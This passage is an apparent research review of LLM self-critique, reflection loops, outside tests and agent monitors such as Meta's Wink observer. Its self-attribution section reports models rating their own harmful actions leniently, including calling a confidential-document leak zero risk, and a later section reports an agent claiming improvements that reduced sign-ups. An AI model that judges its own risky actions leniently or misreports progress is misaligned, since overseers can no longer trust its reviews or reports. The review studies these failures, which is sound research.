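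In one example, the task is to add up the numbers from 1 to N. The model first writes a program that adds them one at a time. It then writes feedback saying that this is slow and suggesting the formula N(N + 1)/2, and uses the formula in the revised program.

### What repeated revision does to accuracy

The recovery rate r and disruption rate d apply to rounds of revision as well as to interruptions, with answers in place of runs. If a(k) is the share of right answers after k rounds, then:

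a(k+1) = a(k)(1 − d) + (1 − a(k))r

The first term counts the right answers that survive the round, and the second counts the wrong ones that the model fixes. Suppose a model starts at 70%, with r = 15% and d = 10%:

a(1) = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 67.5%

Accuracy falls even though r is higher than d, because the model has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. It then falls to 65.6% and 64.2%, and approaches the level at which gains and losses cancel out:

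r/(r + d) = 0.15/0.25 = 60%

A model with the same rates that started at 40% would climb towards 60%, so whether self-critique helps depends on how accurate the model already is. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and changes only 2% of its right answers to wrong ones has to fix 38% of its wrong answers to stay at 95%.

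*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates an LLM's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the rates at which the LLM does each to model repeated revision. According to *Correction and Corruption* (2026), Liu and Meng independently built a similar model in 2026 and tested it on proprietary systems.

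The equation assumes that r and d stay the same in every round. An experiment in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* supports this, but the assumption should fail in some common situations. If some errors are easy to fix, the first round removes most of them and r falls. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third, to 68% and 61%. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as setting up the problem wrongly, which rereading rarely fixes.

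The stopping rule also changes the rates, because once the model approves an answer, it leaves the loop and can't improve or get worse. The equation therefore describes a loop that reconsiders every answer in every round.

### Early gains and a flaw in the tests

Madaan and colleagues tested their loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and report an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The largest gain was in writing dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. These figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the votes in a head-to-head comparison. Equally good replies would have scored 50% each, so the 49-point gain overstates the improvement.

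In maths, the gains were between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT gave the feedback "everything looks good" on 94% of its answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to over 5 points.

Two other methods from 2023, RCI and Reflexion, seemed to do much better on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the tests, in which a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and could not spoil a right one. This sets d to zero, so accuracy can only stay the same or rise, however poor the critique is.

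Random guessing would do almost as well under this rule. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 75.8% of the questions in CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would have fixed half of the errors on average and raised the score to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's own revisions raised it to 89.7% when the correct answers were used to decide when to stop.

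Huang and colleagues then removed the correct answers and let the model decide whether to keep its answer:

| Model and test | First answer | Correct answers decide when to stop | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

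GPT-4 got only four fewer questions right out of 200 on CommonSenseQA, but 13 fewer out of 200 in maths. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA is probably largely due to the prompt. In the published maths examples, the model is told to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. With more neutral prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's maths accuracy fell less, from 91.5% for its first answers to between 90% and 91% after two rounds. None of the prompts improved on the first answers.

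Huang and colleagues found a different problem in one of the Self-Refine tasks, writing text that contains 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that all the concepts had to appear, so the critique supplied a missing instruction. In their rerun with GPT-3.5, self-critique raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. Putting the instruction in the first prompt raised coverage to 81.8% without any critique, and adding self-critique then lowered it to 75.1%.

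### Planning, the main positive result

Early tests of self-critique in planning were also discouraging. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) used Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. With self-critique, 55 of 100 plans were correct, compared with 88 when a program checked each plan and reported its errors. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that self-critique loops often did worse than the model's first answer.

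Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by telling the model exactly how to check a plan. For each action, it has to:

1. find the conditions that the action requires;
2. check whether they hold at that point;
3. apply the action and write down the new state.

If the model concludes that the plan is wrong, it writes another, with the failed plans and critiques in its prompt, for up to 10 rounds. In one published example, the first plan included picking up a block that had another on top of it. The second had a similar mistake with a different block, and the third included picking up a block from the table when it was on another block. The model caught all three errors, but its fourth plan repeated the first, and the model approved it after checking a different list of steps.

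The table shows the results with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column uses a program that never misjudges a plan.

| Task | First plan | Self-critique | Program checks the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder version | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid (moving through rooms) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
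| Mini-Grid, harder version | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Most of these gains are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain on the harder Mini-Grid tasks could be. Taking a vote among five critiques raised the first Blocksworld score further, to 89.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the same tasks without voting, while the smaller Gemma 2 didn't improve on Blocksworld.

Most of the improvement comes from the checking procedure. Bohnet and colleagues weakened the critique prompt in stages on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks:

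| Critique prompt | First plan | After 10 rounds | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the task and the three-step check | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Three-step check, without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Instruction to verify every action | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Instruction to reason about the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

With the weakest prompt, the loop made fewer calls because the model approved plans sooner, including wrong ones. With a full prompt and worked examples, the model's most common mistake was still approving bad plans, but it very rarely rejected good ones. Because good plans are rarely rejected, d stays close to zero without access to the right answer, and accuracy can keep rising.

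The model may be able to get these gains just by making new plans until the critic approves one, without learning from the critiques. Suppose each new plan has a 50% chance of being right, and the critic approves all the right plans and one in six of the wrong ones. The final plan is then right in 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/6) ≈ 86% of cases, about the score for three to five blocks. This is only an illustration, since real problems vary in difficulty. Hiding the old plans and critiques from the model would show how much they contribute.

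Blocksworld is also unusually well suited to self-critique, because its rules are complete and simple enough to apply mechanically. A coding agent can check a patch against its own understanding of the program, but if that understanding is wrong, even careful step-by-step checking will repeat the error.

### Training a model to criticise itself

*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested self-critique on models trained to reason at length before answering. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each made 16 attempts at each of 30 competition maths problems from AIME 2024. Prompting the models to criticise and revise their answers raised accuracy from 57.1% to 58.7% for the smaller model and from 72.1% to 72.9% for the larger one.

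These gains of 1.6 and 0.8 points are about eight and four answers out of 480, so they could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues also report that the smaller model never produced an informative critique, and the larger one did in only 8.5% of cases. Any real improvement therefore probably came from having another attempt.

They then fine-tuned both models on 1,730 examples, which included critiques and corrected solutions. Larger models wrote the critiques after being told whether each answer was right. The trained models criticise their own answers without this information, but outside feedback shaped what they learned.

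| AIME 2024 | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.7% | 72.1% |
| Trained on the same problems without critiques | 57.1% | 74.6% |
| Double-Checker, first answer | 57.3% | 77.7% |
| Double-Checker, after one critique | 62.7% | 79.8% |

The smaller model reached about 66.5% after further rounds, so almost all of its gain came from criticising and revising its answers. The larger model gained 5.6 of its 7.7 points before critiquing any answers, so training on critiques apparently improved its ordinary reasoning. The remaining 2.1 points are well within the uncertainty of a 30-problem test.

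The smaller model also improved from 20.7% to 44.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But GPQA questions have four options, so the original model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It may often have failed to give a usable answer, in which case part of the gain comes from answering in a usable form rather than from better scientific reasoning.

### Errors a model misses in its own work

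A model can fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer, which the model then continues. For example, a model may correct a user who claims that 1 + 1 = 3 but accept the same claim when it appears in its own answer.

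Tsui measures the difference as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own answer / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that corrects 60% of the errors in users' messages but only 21% of the same errors in its own answers has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89.3%, so the models could often find the mistake when prompted to reconsider.

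The errors in this test were inserted, and the effect was much smaller for natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a lower bound on how many they could have caught in their own work, but it suggests that for most natural errors, the model either doesn't know the right answer or needs more help than seeing the error attributed to someone else.

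In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also judge their own actions more leniently. They asked 10 models to rate code patches and other actions, such as forwarding an email, presented in different formats. In the neutral format, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the others, it appeared in the model's own earlier message or in the same message as the rating.

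GPT-5 rated its own patches for SWE-bench tasks. In a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's earlier message and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same message. Its ratings rose mainly for faulty patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone doesn't explain the drop.

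The effect can be larger for harmful actions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction if they had written the patch earlier in the conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked the document. Large shifts toward higher risk ratings were 5 to 10 times less common.

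Telling a model that it wrote the patch made little difference. In a new conversation, a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a 10-point scale, whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody as the author. An operator can therefore avoid much of the bias by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a review. This takes more computation, because the model has to process the material again instead of reusing its earlier work. A new conversation also can't give the model knowledge it lacks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer.

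### Have reasoning models changed the picture?

Models trained to reason at length are much better at correcting themselves while they write. In Tsui's tests, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors inserted into its answers with reasoning mode off, and from 89.4% with it on. Most reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning examples had a 49% blind spot on trivial questions.

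But they aren't necessarily good at reviewing a finished answer. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before rating its own code, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues' prompted models already reasoned at length and gained almost nothing from a separate critique.

These results are consistent with each other if reasoning models do most of their useful self-correction before answering. A later critique then has fewer errors to find, and the model has already missed the remaining ones once. In the repeated-revision model, too, high initial accuracy means that revision can spoil more correct answers and fix fewer wrong ones. A separate round of self-critique may therefore help reasoning models less than it helped the models of 2023, even though reasoning models are better at finding errors.

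However, the newest models that Khullar and colleagues tested are from August 2025, and current models might judge their own work more strictly.

### Spending the same computation on independent attempts

A fair test of self-critique must count the extra model calls it uses. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one round of self-critique used three calls, one each for the answer, the critique and the revision. It lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths from 75.9% to 75.1%. In a separate experiment with an earlier version of GPT-3.5, generating three answers independently and taking the most common one raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

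They made a direct comparison between voting and debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers and revise their own:

| Number of responses | Debate | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate differs slightly from self-critique because each copy of the model also sees other answers, which should make mistakes easier to spot. But Tayal and colleagues report that more recent debate methods still don't consistently outperform simpler single-agent methods.

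The comparison could come out differently for a model trained to criticise itself. The smaller Double-Checker model used an average of 13,500 tokens for its first answer to an AIME problem and 24,900 after three rounds of critique. Two independent answers would take about 27,000 tokens, and a vote between two answers is no better than picking one at random when they disagree. Trained self-critique therefore looks like the better choice for this number of tokens. Voting might catch up with three or more answers, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

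Bohnet and colleagues don't include independent attempts as a baseline either. Voting wouldn't work well in Blocksworld because many different plans can solve the same problem. A better baseline would be to generate several plans independently and have the model check each with the three-step procedure. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* found that making many guesses worked well without any critique when a reliable program picked out a correct one.

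### From single answers to agent runs

Almost all of this evidence concerns single answers, plans or patches. Self-critique is both more useful and more dangerous for an agent working on a long task.

The timing of self-critique matters more for agents because some of their actions are irreversible. A model can revise a maths answer several times before anyone sees it, but once an agent has sent a mistaken email, no later critique can correct it. An agent therefore has to critique an irreversible action before taking it, and wrongly approving one does more harm than wrongly approving a draft.

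Reviewing every step also creates more chances to reject good ones, and even with a low error rate, wrong rejections add up over a long run. A wrong rejection wouldn't necessarily make the run fail, because the agent can often find another acceptable action, as in the goal-check experiments. But in Vasudev and colleagues' trial, where a separate critic chose when to interrupt, interruptions lowered success even when the agent's own model wrote the feedback.

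Independent attempts are also harder to use, because an agent can't, for example, make three payments and keep the best one. It can instead propose several next actions and choose one before acting, as CANDID does for suspected loops. If the agent's own model makes that choice, it relies on the same judgement as self-critique.

Khullar and colleagues come closest to testing self-critique of agent actions, but they studied simple cases, not long runs with many turns. The bias might grow as an agent invests more steps in a plan, or shrink as its earlier messages become a smaller part of what it reads. Bouzenia and Pradel's suggestion that coding agents should use self-critique therefore still has little direct support. A fair test would need to give the agent without self-critique as much extra computation as the critique uses.

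## Self-critique backed by tests and outside measurements

Outside feedback, such as a failing test or a measured outcome, gives an agent evidence that doesn't come from its own model. The agent can use this evidence to decide whether to stop and to identify what went wrong.

As in the tests that Huang and colleagues criticised, knowing when to stop can raise accuracy even if the critique is useless. The model in the earlier example, which starts at 70% and fixes 15% of its wrong answers in each round, fell to 67.5% after one round because it also spoiled right ones. If a perfect test ends the loop as soon as an answer is right, accuracy rises instead:

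a(1) = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 74.5%

A second round raises it to 78.3%. The model could get some of these gains by trying again without using the test output, so an experiment has to compare critique with plain retries that stop on the same signal to show that critique helps.

### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built the original agent loop of this kind:

1. An actor, which is a language model, attempts the task.
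2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the loop ends.
3. If it failed, a language model reads the log and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The reflection goes into a memory that holds the last one to three reflections.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the memory in its prompt.

In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from the desk that had the lamp on it, then looked for a lamp at another desk, and failed. In its reflection, the agent noted where the lamp was, and it succeeded on the next attempt.

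The evaluator's verdict came from a different source on each kind of task:

| Tasks | Source of the success signal | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | The environment reports completion, and a rule ends attempts that loop or exceed 30 actions | about 75% | 97% |
| HotPotQA (questions, GPT-4) | A program compares the answer with the correct one | 39% | 51% |
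| HumanEval (Python) | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP (Python) | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |

The scores are outdated because the models date from 2023 or earlier, but the sources of the signal still matter. The HotPotQA setup has the flaw that Huang and colleagues identified, because it uses the correct answer to decide when the agent should retry, and a deployed agent wouldn't have that answer. The coding setup is more realistic because the model wrote up to six tests for each problem and ran them itself.

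Shinn and colleagues compared reflection with plain retries on HotPotQA. The plain retries solved none of the questions that had failed at first, which made reflection look essential. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o mini in *VRL-Bench* and got a different result. Over five attempts, plain retries raised the share of solved questions from 36% to 50%, and retries with reflections raised it to 49%. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 74.6% of tasks within six attempts without reflections and 76.1% with them.

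An experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of reflection and tests separately. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 52% with reflection but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with both. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so chance could explain the results. Still, reflection without tests plausibly hurt because the agent couldn't tell when its program was right and kept making harmful edits.

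Later methods gave the critic other kinds of evidence. In CRITIC (2024), a model uses outside tools to check its answers. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) cites CRITIC as evidence that critique can help when it draws on outside information.

### Feedback or just another attempt?

A retry with feedback combines at least three things: another attempt, information about the failure, and the model's written reflection. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated them on 378 short Python tasks, using small coding models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight retries per task. In every condition, retries stopped once a program passed the benchmark's tests.

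| What the model saw before each retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to reflect first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

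With test feedback, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than when it was simply asked again. Adding the test output to a bare failure notice made no measurable improvement at any model size. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the task. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (2025) similarly found that simple step-by-step prompting often did better than Reflexion when both could retry.

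The penalty shrinks as the models improve, and at 7 billion parameters the differences could easily be due to chance. The result may therefore not hold for the much larger models that run most agents, or for bugs that span several files.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested real coding agents more closely in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* GPT-5.4 mini tried to fix each of 75 real Python bugs six times and failed 181 times in total. The researchers then had it retry each failed attempt once under each of five conditions. The agent could run the bug's tests during every retry, so the experiment measures what a record of the earlier failure adds to ordinary test feedback.

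| What the retry received | Passed the bug's tests | Also passed the project's other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| Lesson the model wrote from the transcript | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| Automatic digest of the test errors | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 30.9% |

All four kinds of record scored higher than a plain retry, but none of the gains is statistically significant. The reflection step showed no benefit on the bug's tests. The lesson scored 1.7 points below the transcript that the model wrote it from (95% interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 points better), and writing it required an extra model call.

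A smaller study could easily have overstated the effect. After the first 46 tasks, the transcript's advantage was 18.6 points and appeared significant. The other 29 tasks showed a loss of 5.9 points, which reduced the overall gain to 9.4.

Much of the apparent benefit came from fewer agents giving up without editing the code. Plain retries left the code unchanged in 30.9% of cases, compared with 13.8% for retries with the transcript. Telling agents only that the last attempt had failed didn't have a significant effect. These agents had only eight responses per attempt, and fewer of them might stop without an edit if they were allowed more responses.

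In Bai and colleagues' main experiment, each agent had up to six complete attempts at web tasks. They compared plain retries with Reflexion's memory:

| Model | Short browser tasks: plain / Reflexion | Online shopping: plain / Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% / 88.9% | 45% / 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% / 85.9% | 39% / 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% / 81.2% | 50% / 46% |

GPT-5.4 nano's 16-point gain on shopping tasks is too large to be luck (95% interval 8 to 25 points), but GLM did slightly worse with reflections than without them on both kinds of task. Runs with and without reflections were allowed the same number of attempts, but those with reflections used extra model calls to write them.

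Reflections may hurt when they commit the agent to a wrong explanation. In one shopping task, the agent with reflections failed all six attempts, while the agent without them tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. On ALFWorld, leaving the reflections out of a random quarter of retries gave the best result, 81.3%. Bai and colleagues also built a scheduler that lists several possible approaches after each failure and divides the remaining attempts among them. It beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the two gains with GLM could be due to chance.

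### When the content of the feedback helps

Feedback seems to help most when it names a fault the model can fix. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that break optimisation problems into parts. A judge sometimes rejects an agent's method and explains why. Of 119 failed first attempts, one retry with reflection fixed 94, while a fresh attempt fixed 67. After the judge rejected a method, the next attempt passed the judge's check in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and 40 of 101 without it.

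The advantage was mostly speed, since with ten attempts allowed, reflection solved 970 of 972 cases and fresh attempts solved 963. The advantage disappeared for GPT-6 Luna, whose failures mostly produced feedback that the result missed its target, without a reason. Within three attempts, Luna solved 75 of 81 problems with reflection and 76 without it.

*REFLEX* (2026) tested whether a critic needs correct evidence to be useful. In each condition, the system had the same budget of model calls to improve a controller for a simulated two-part pendulum. It reached its target in an average of 5.5 calls when the critic had correct evidence about the controller's behaviour, 9.5 when the critic had a blank image, 10.3 with no critic, and 14.7 when the critic had evidence from a different controller. There were only 10 runs per condition and all of them eventually reached the target, but the results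 suggest that a critic with wrong evidence can be worse than no critic.

Aphale and Singh found a case where feedback helped even when it didn't match the failure. A small model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. After a failure, the model got short instructions chosen from a lookup table, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. Within five retries, this fixed 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% for plain retries. Instructions chosen for a different failure fixed 86.1%, as did using the same instructions for every failure on a task.

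So the robot's model mostly needed general advice that was missing from its first prompt, much as Huang and colleagues found an instruction missing in a Self-Refine task. Giving the advice from the start raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although this version also changed other wording in the prompt. On a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, the standard advice to grasp the centre lowered the recovery rate on retries from 97.5% to 82.5%. An operator should therefore check whether a better first prompt would be enough before building a feedback loop.

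Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, went further and removed test feedback from complete coding agents by telling Claude Code and Codex not to run tests and leaving the projects' dependencies uninstalled. Across 400 attempts in each condition, the agents solved 1.25 percentage points more tasks with unrestricted testing. They solved 21 tasks only with testing and 16 only without it, so the true benefit could plausibly be zero or as much as four points. Working without tests cut Claude Code's token use by more than half.

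Test results could still be useful. These agents made only one edit in between 54% and 66% of their attempts, so there was often no revision for the tests to guide. The bugs also come from SWE-bench, where strong models usually find the right file just by reading. Tests might matter more when the agent can't work out a program's behaviour from its code.

### One agent, three judges

Many goals have no test suite. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to increase sign-ups on a website by editing its landing page, registration steps and marketing text. A simulator outside the agent's reach counted how many of a fixed group of artificial users signed up. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and a judge decided whether to keep it or restore the previous version.

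They ran the same agent with three different judges:

- The agent judged itself, which meant that its own claim of improvement was enough.
- A stronger model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could slow the page.
- An outcome judge accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

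Each judge oversaw three runs of six cycles. All runs started from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Judge | Changes accepted (of 18) | Accepted changes that reduced sign-ups | Highest average | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured outcome | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In all 54 cycles, the agent claimed that its change would increase sign-ups, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed level or fell. The early changes usually helped because the original page had obvious faults. In one self-judged run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. The agent then added customer testimonials and other standard marketing features, and sign-ups fell to 91 while it recorded six improvements in a row.

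The stronger model accepted 4 of 10 harmful changes (40%) and rejected 3 of 8 useful ones (37.5%), so its verdicts can't be distinguished from guesses (p ≈ 0.64). One of the harmful changes it accepted added a new banner and a list of benefits. The model approved this as a clean improvement, but it made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23.

The outcome judge's zero is true by definition, because it accepts only changes that raise the measured number. A second task tested the idea better by showing the stronger model the success criterion, a list of five written requirements for the page, such as having exactly three registration steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no errors there. When the agent judged itself, 50% of the changes it accepted still achieved nothing, because nobody checked its claims against the list.

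Park and Choi conclude that a judge's access to the outcome matters more than its quality. The contrast between the two tasks supports this, and so does a variant in which the outcome judge returned only "accepted" or "rejected". The final average was 110.0, about the same as when the judge also returned sign-up figures. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding bad changes, as in Verma's experiment, where a reliable test selected among plain retries.

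The study is a pilot with one agent, one open-ended task and three runs per judge. It also relies on a simulator that calculates sign-ups from four features of the page, using weights that the researchers chose and the stronger model couldn't know. Different weights would give different error rates. Park and Choi reply that real experiments on websites also find that most plausible ideas fail to help, which makes the direction of the result believable but not its size. They also changed their definition of an error after registering it. Originally, only accepted changes with exactly zero effect counted as errors, and by that definition no judge made any errors on the sign-up task.

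Real outcomes are much harder to measure than simulated ones. If 5% of a web page's visitors sign up, detecting a rise to 5.5% takes roughly 30,000 visitors for each version of the page. An agent that proposes a change every hour would have to wait a long time for each result or act on noise.

The chosen metric can also be the wrong one. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose by seven. The stronger model rejected this change because it would let in unverified accounts. Park and Choi's scoring counts the rejection as an error, though many website owners would agree with the model.

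### Tests that miss the mistake

Coding agents face the same problem when a patch passes the tests but is still wrong. In the page-count example, suppose the agent had used the bug report to write its own test, which checks that 41 results give three pages. The "+ 1" edit passes this test. Only a test where the number of results is a multiple of 20, such as 40, exposes the mistake. An agent that missed that case when writing the fix may well miss it when writing the test.

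Retrying can't make up for weak tests. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, the tests pass every right patch, and they catch a share c of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps making independent attempts until one passes, the chance that its final patch is right is:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct (p = 50%), final accuracy is 95% when the tests catch 95% of wrong patches, but 71% when they catch only 60%, however many retries the agent has. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that keeps making a mistake its tests miss would do worse.

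Shinn and colleagues measured this effect in Reflexion. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and the loop improved the score by 11 points. On MBPP, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and the score fell by three points. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests, 59% were correct, so the loop often prompted the model to repair working code.

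Newer agents still have this problem. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failed cases had passed the agent's own checks, compared with 11% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open model. A stronger agent's remaining failures may be harder to notice because it has already fixed the ones its tests can detect. This helps explain why access to testing made so little difference to the resolve rate.

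*REAgent* (2026) checked model-written tests against the developers' real fixes. To count as correct, tests of the bug had to fail before the fix and pass after it, and tests of existing behaviour had to pass both times. With a simple prompt, only 13% of the tests were correct. *REAgent*'s more elaborate method raised this to between 23% and 46%, and even these imperfect tests can help agents solve more tasks. Chen and colleagues observe that agents also use their own tests to print values and see how a program behaves. A test can be useful for that even if it doesn't reliably show whether the code is correct.

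Human-written tests can also mislead an agent if it sees only some of them. Ye and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the retries that had passed the tests for the bug. Among retries given the earlier attempt's test output, as a transcript or a digest, 36 of 207 (17%) failed another test that the developers' fix passes, compared with 6 of 121 (5%) among plain retries and those given only a written lesson.

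The researchers added this check after seeing the main results, and many of the extra failures involved code formatting in a single project. But an agent that sees how its last patch failed may write the next one to pass those particular tests, which could explain the pattern. Running a wider set of tests that the agent hasn't seen would catch some of these patches.

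## Checks in deployed systems

Most of the work people give to deployed agents doesn't come with tests that score the result, as benchmark tasks do. Developers therefore have to judge whether a check helps from indirect signs, such as how often tool calls fail or users have to step in.

The most informative study comes from Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent inside the Visual Studio Code editor. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that watches the agent's runs and advises the agent when it goes wrong. They tested the monitor on live traffic, with and without the advice.

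### Problems in ordinary coding sessions

Meta's developers can mark a run with "Like" or "Dislike". Nanda and colleagues studied hundreds of disliked runs and grouped the problems into types. They then had a language model look for each type in roughly 42,900 runs, sampled at random over five weeks:

| Problem | Typical case | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | The agent ignores a constraint or the user's feedback | 16.0% |
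| Tool call failures | The agent keeps calling a tool with invalid inputs | 14.0% |
| Unrequested changes | The agent edits unrelated files | 6.6% |
| Loops | The agent makes the same call three or more times in a row | 5.2% |
| At least one of these | | 29.2% |

The 29.2% is a rough figure. Nanda and colleagues required the labelling model to have a precision of at least 80%. If one flagged run in five were a false alarm, the model would have correctly flagged about 23% of all runs. It must also have missed some problems, but they don't report its recall.

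The list is also based on what users noticed and disliked. It has no category for a patch that follows the instructions and touches only the right files but is still wrong, like the "+ 1" edit in the page-count example.

### How Wink steps in

Every few steps, the scaffold sends the run so far to an observer, a separate language model that runs while the agent continues. If the observer finds one of the listed problems, it writes advice on what to do and what to avoid. The scaffold inserts the advice into the agent's conversation as a system reminder, which the developer doesn't see.

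In one run, a developer told the agent to review some changes with a particular tool on its "thorough" setting. The agent instead began gathering the changes and reading the code itself. The observer named the tool and the setting in its advice, and the agent then used them.

The agent never waits for the observer, so checking doesn't slow it down. But the advice can arrive late, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases where the agent had already corrected itself. This kind of monitor also can't stop an irreversible action, because it comments only on steps the agent has already taken.

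### The shadow test

In one experiment, Wink checked two groups of runs every five steps. When it found a problem, it gave advice in only one of the groups.

| | Runs | Checks | Checks that found a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 711 | 3,864 | 18.61% |
| Detection and advice | 759 | 4,168 | 15.14% |

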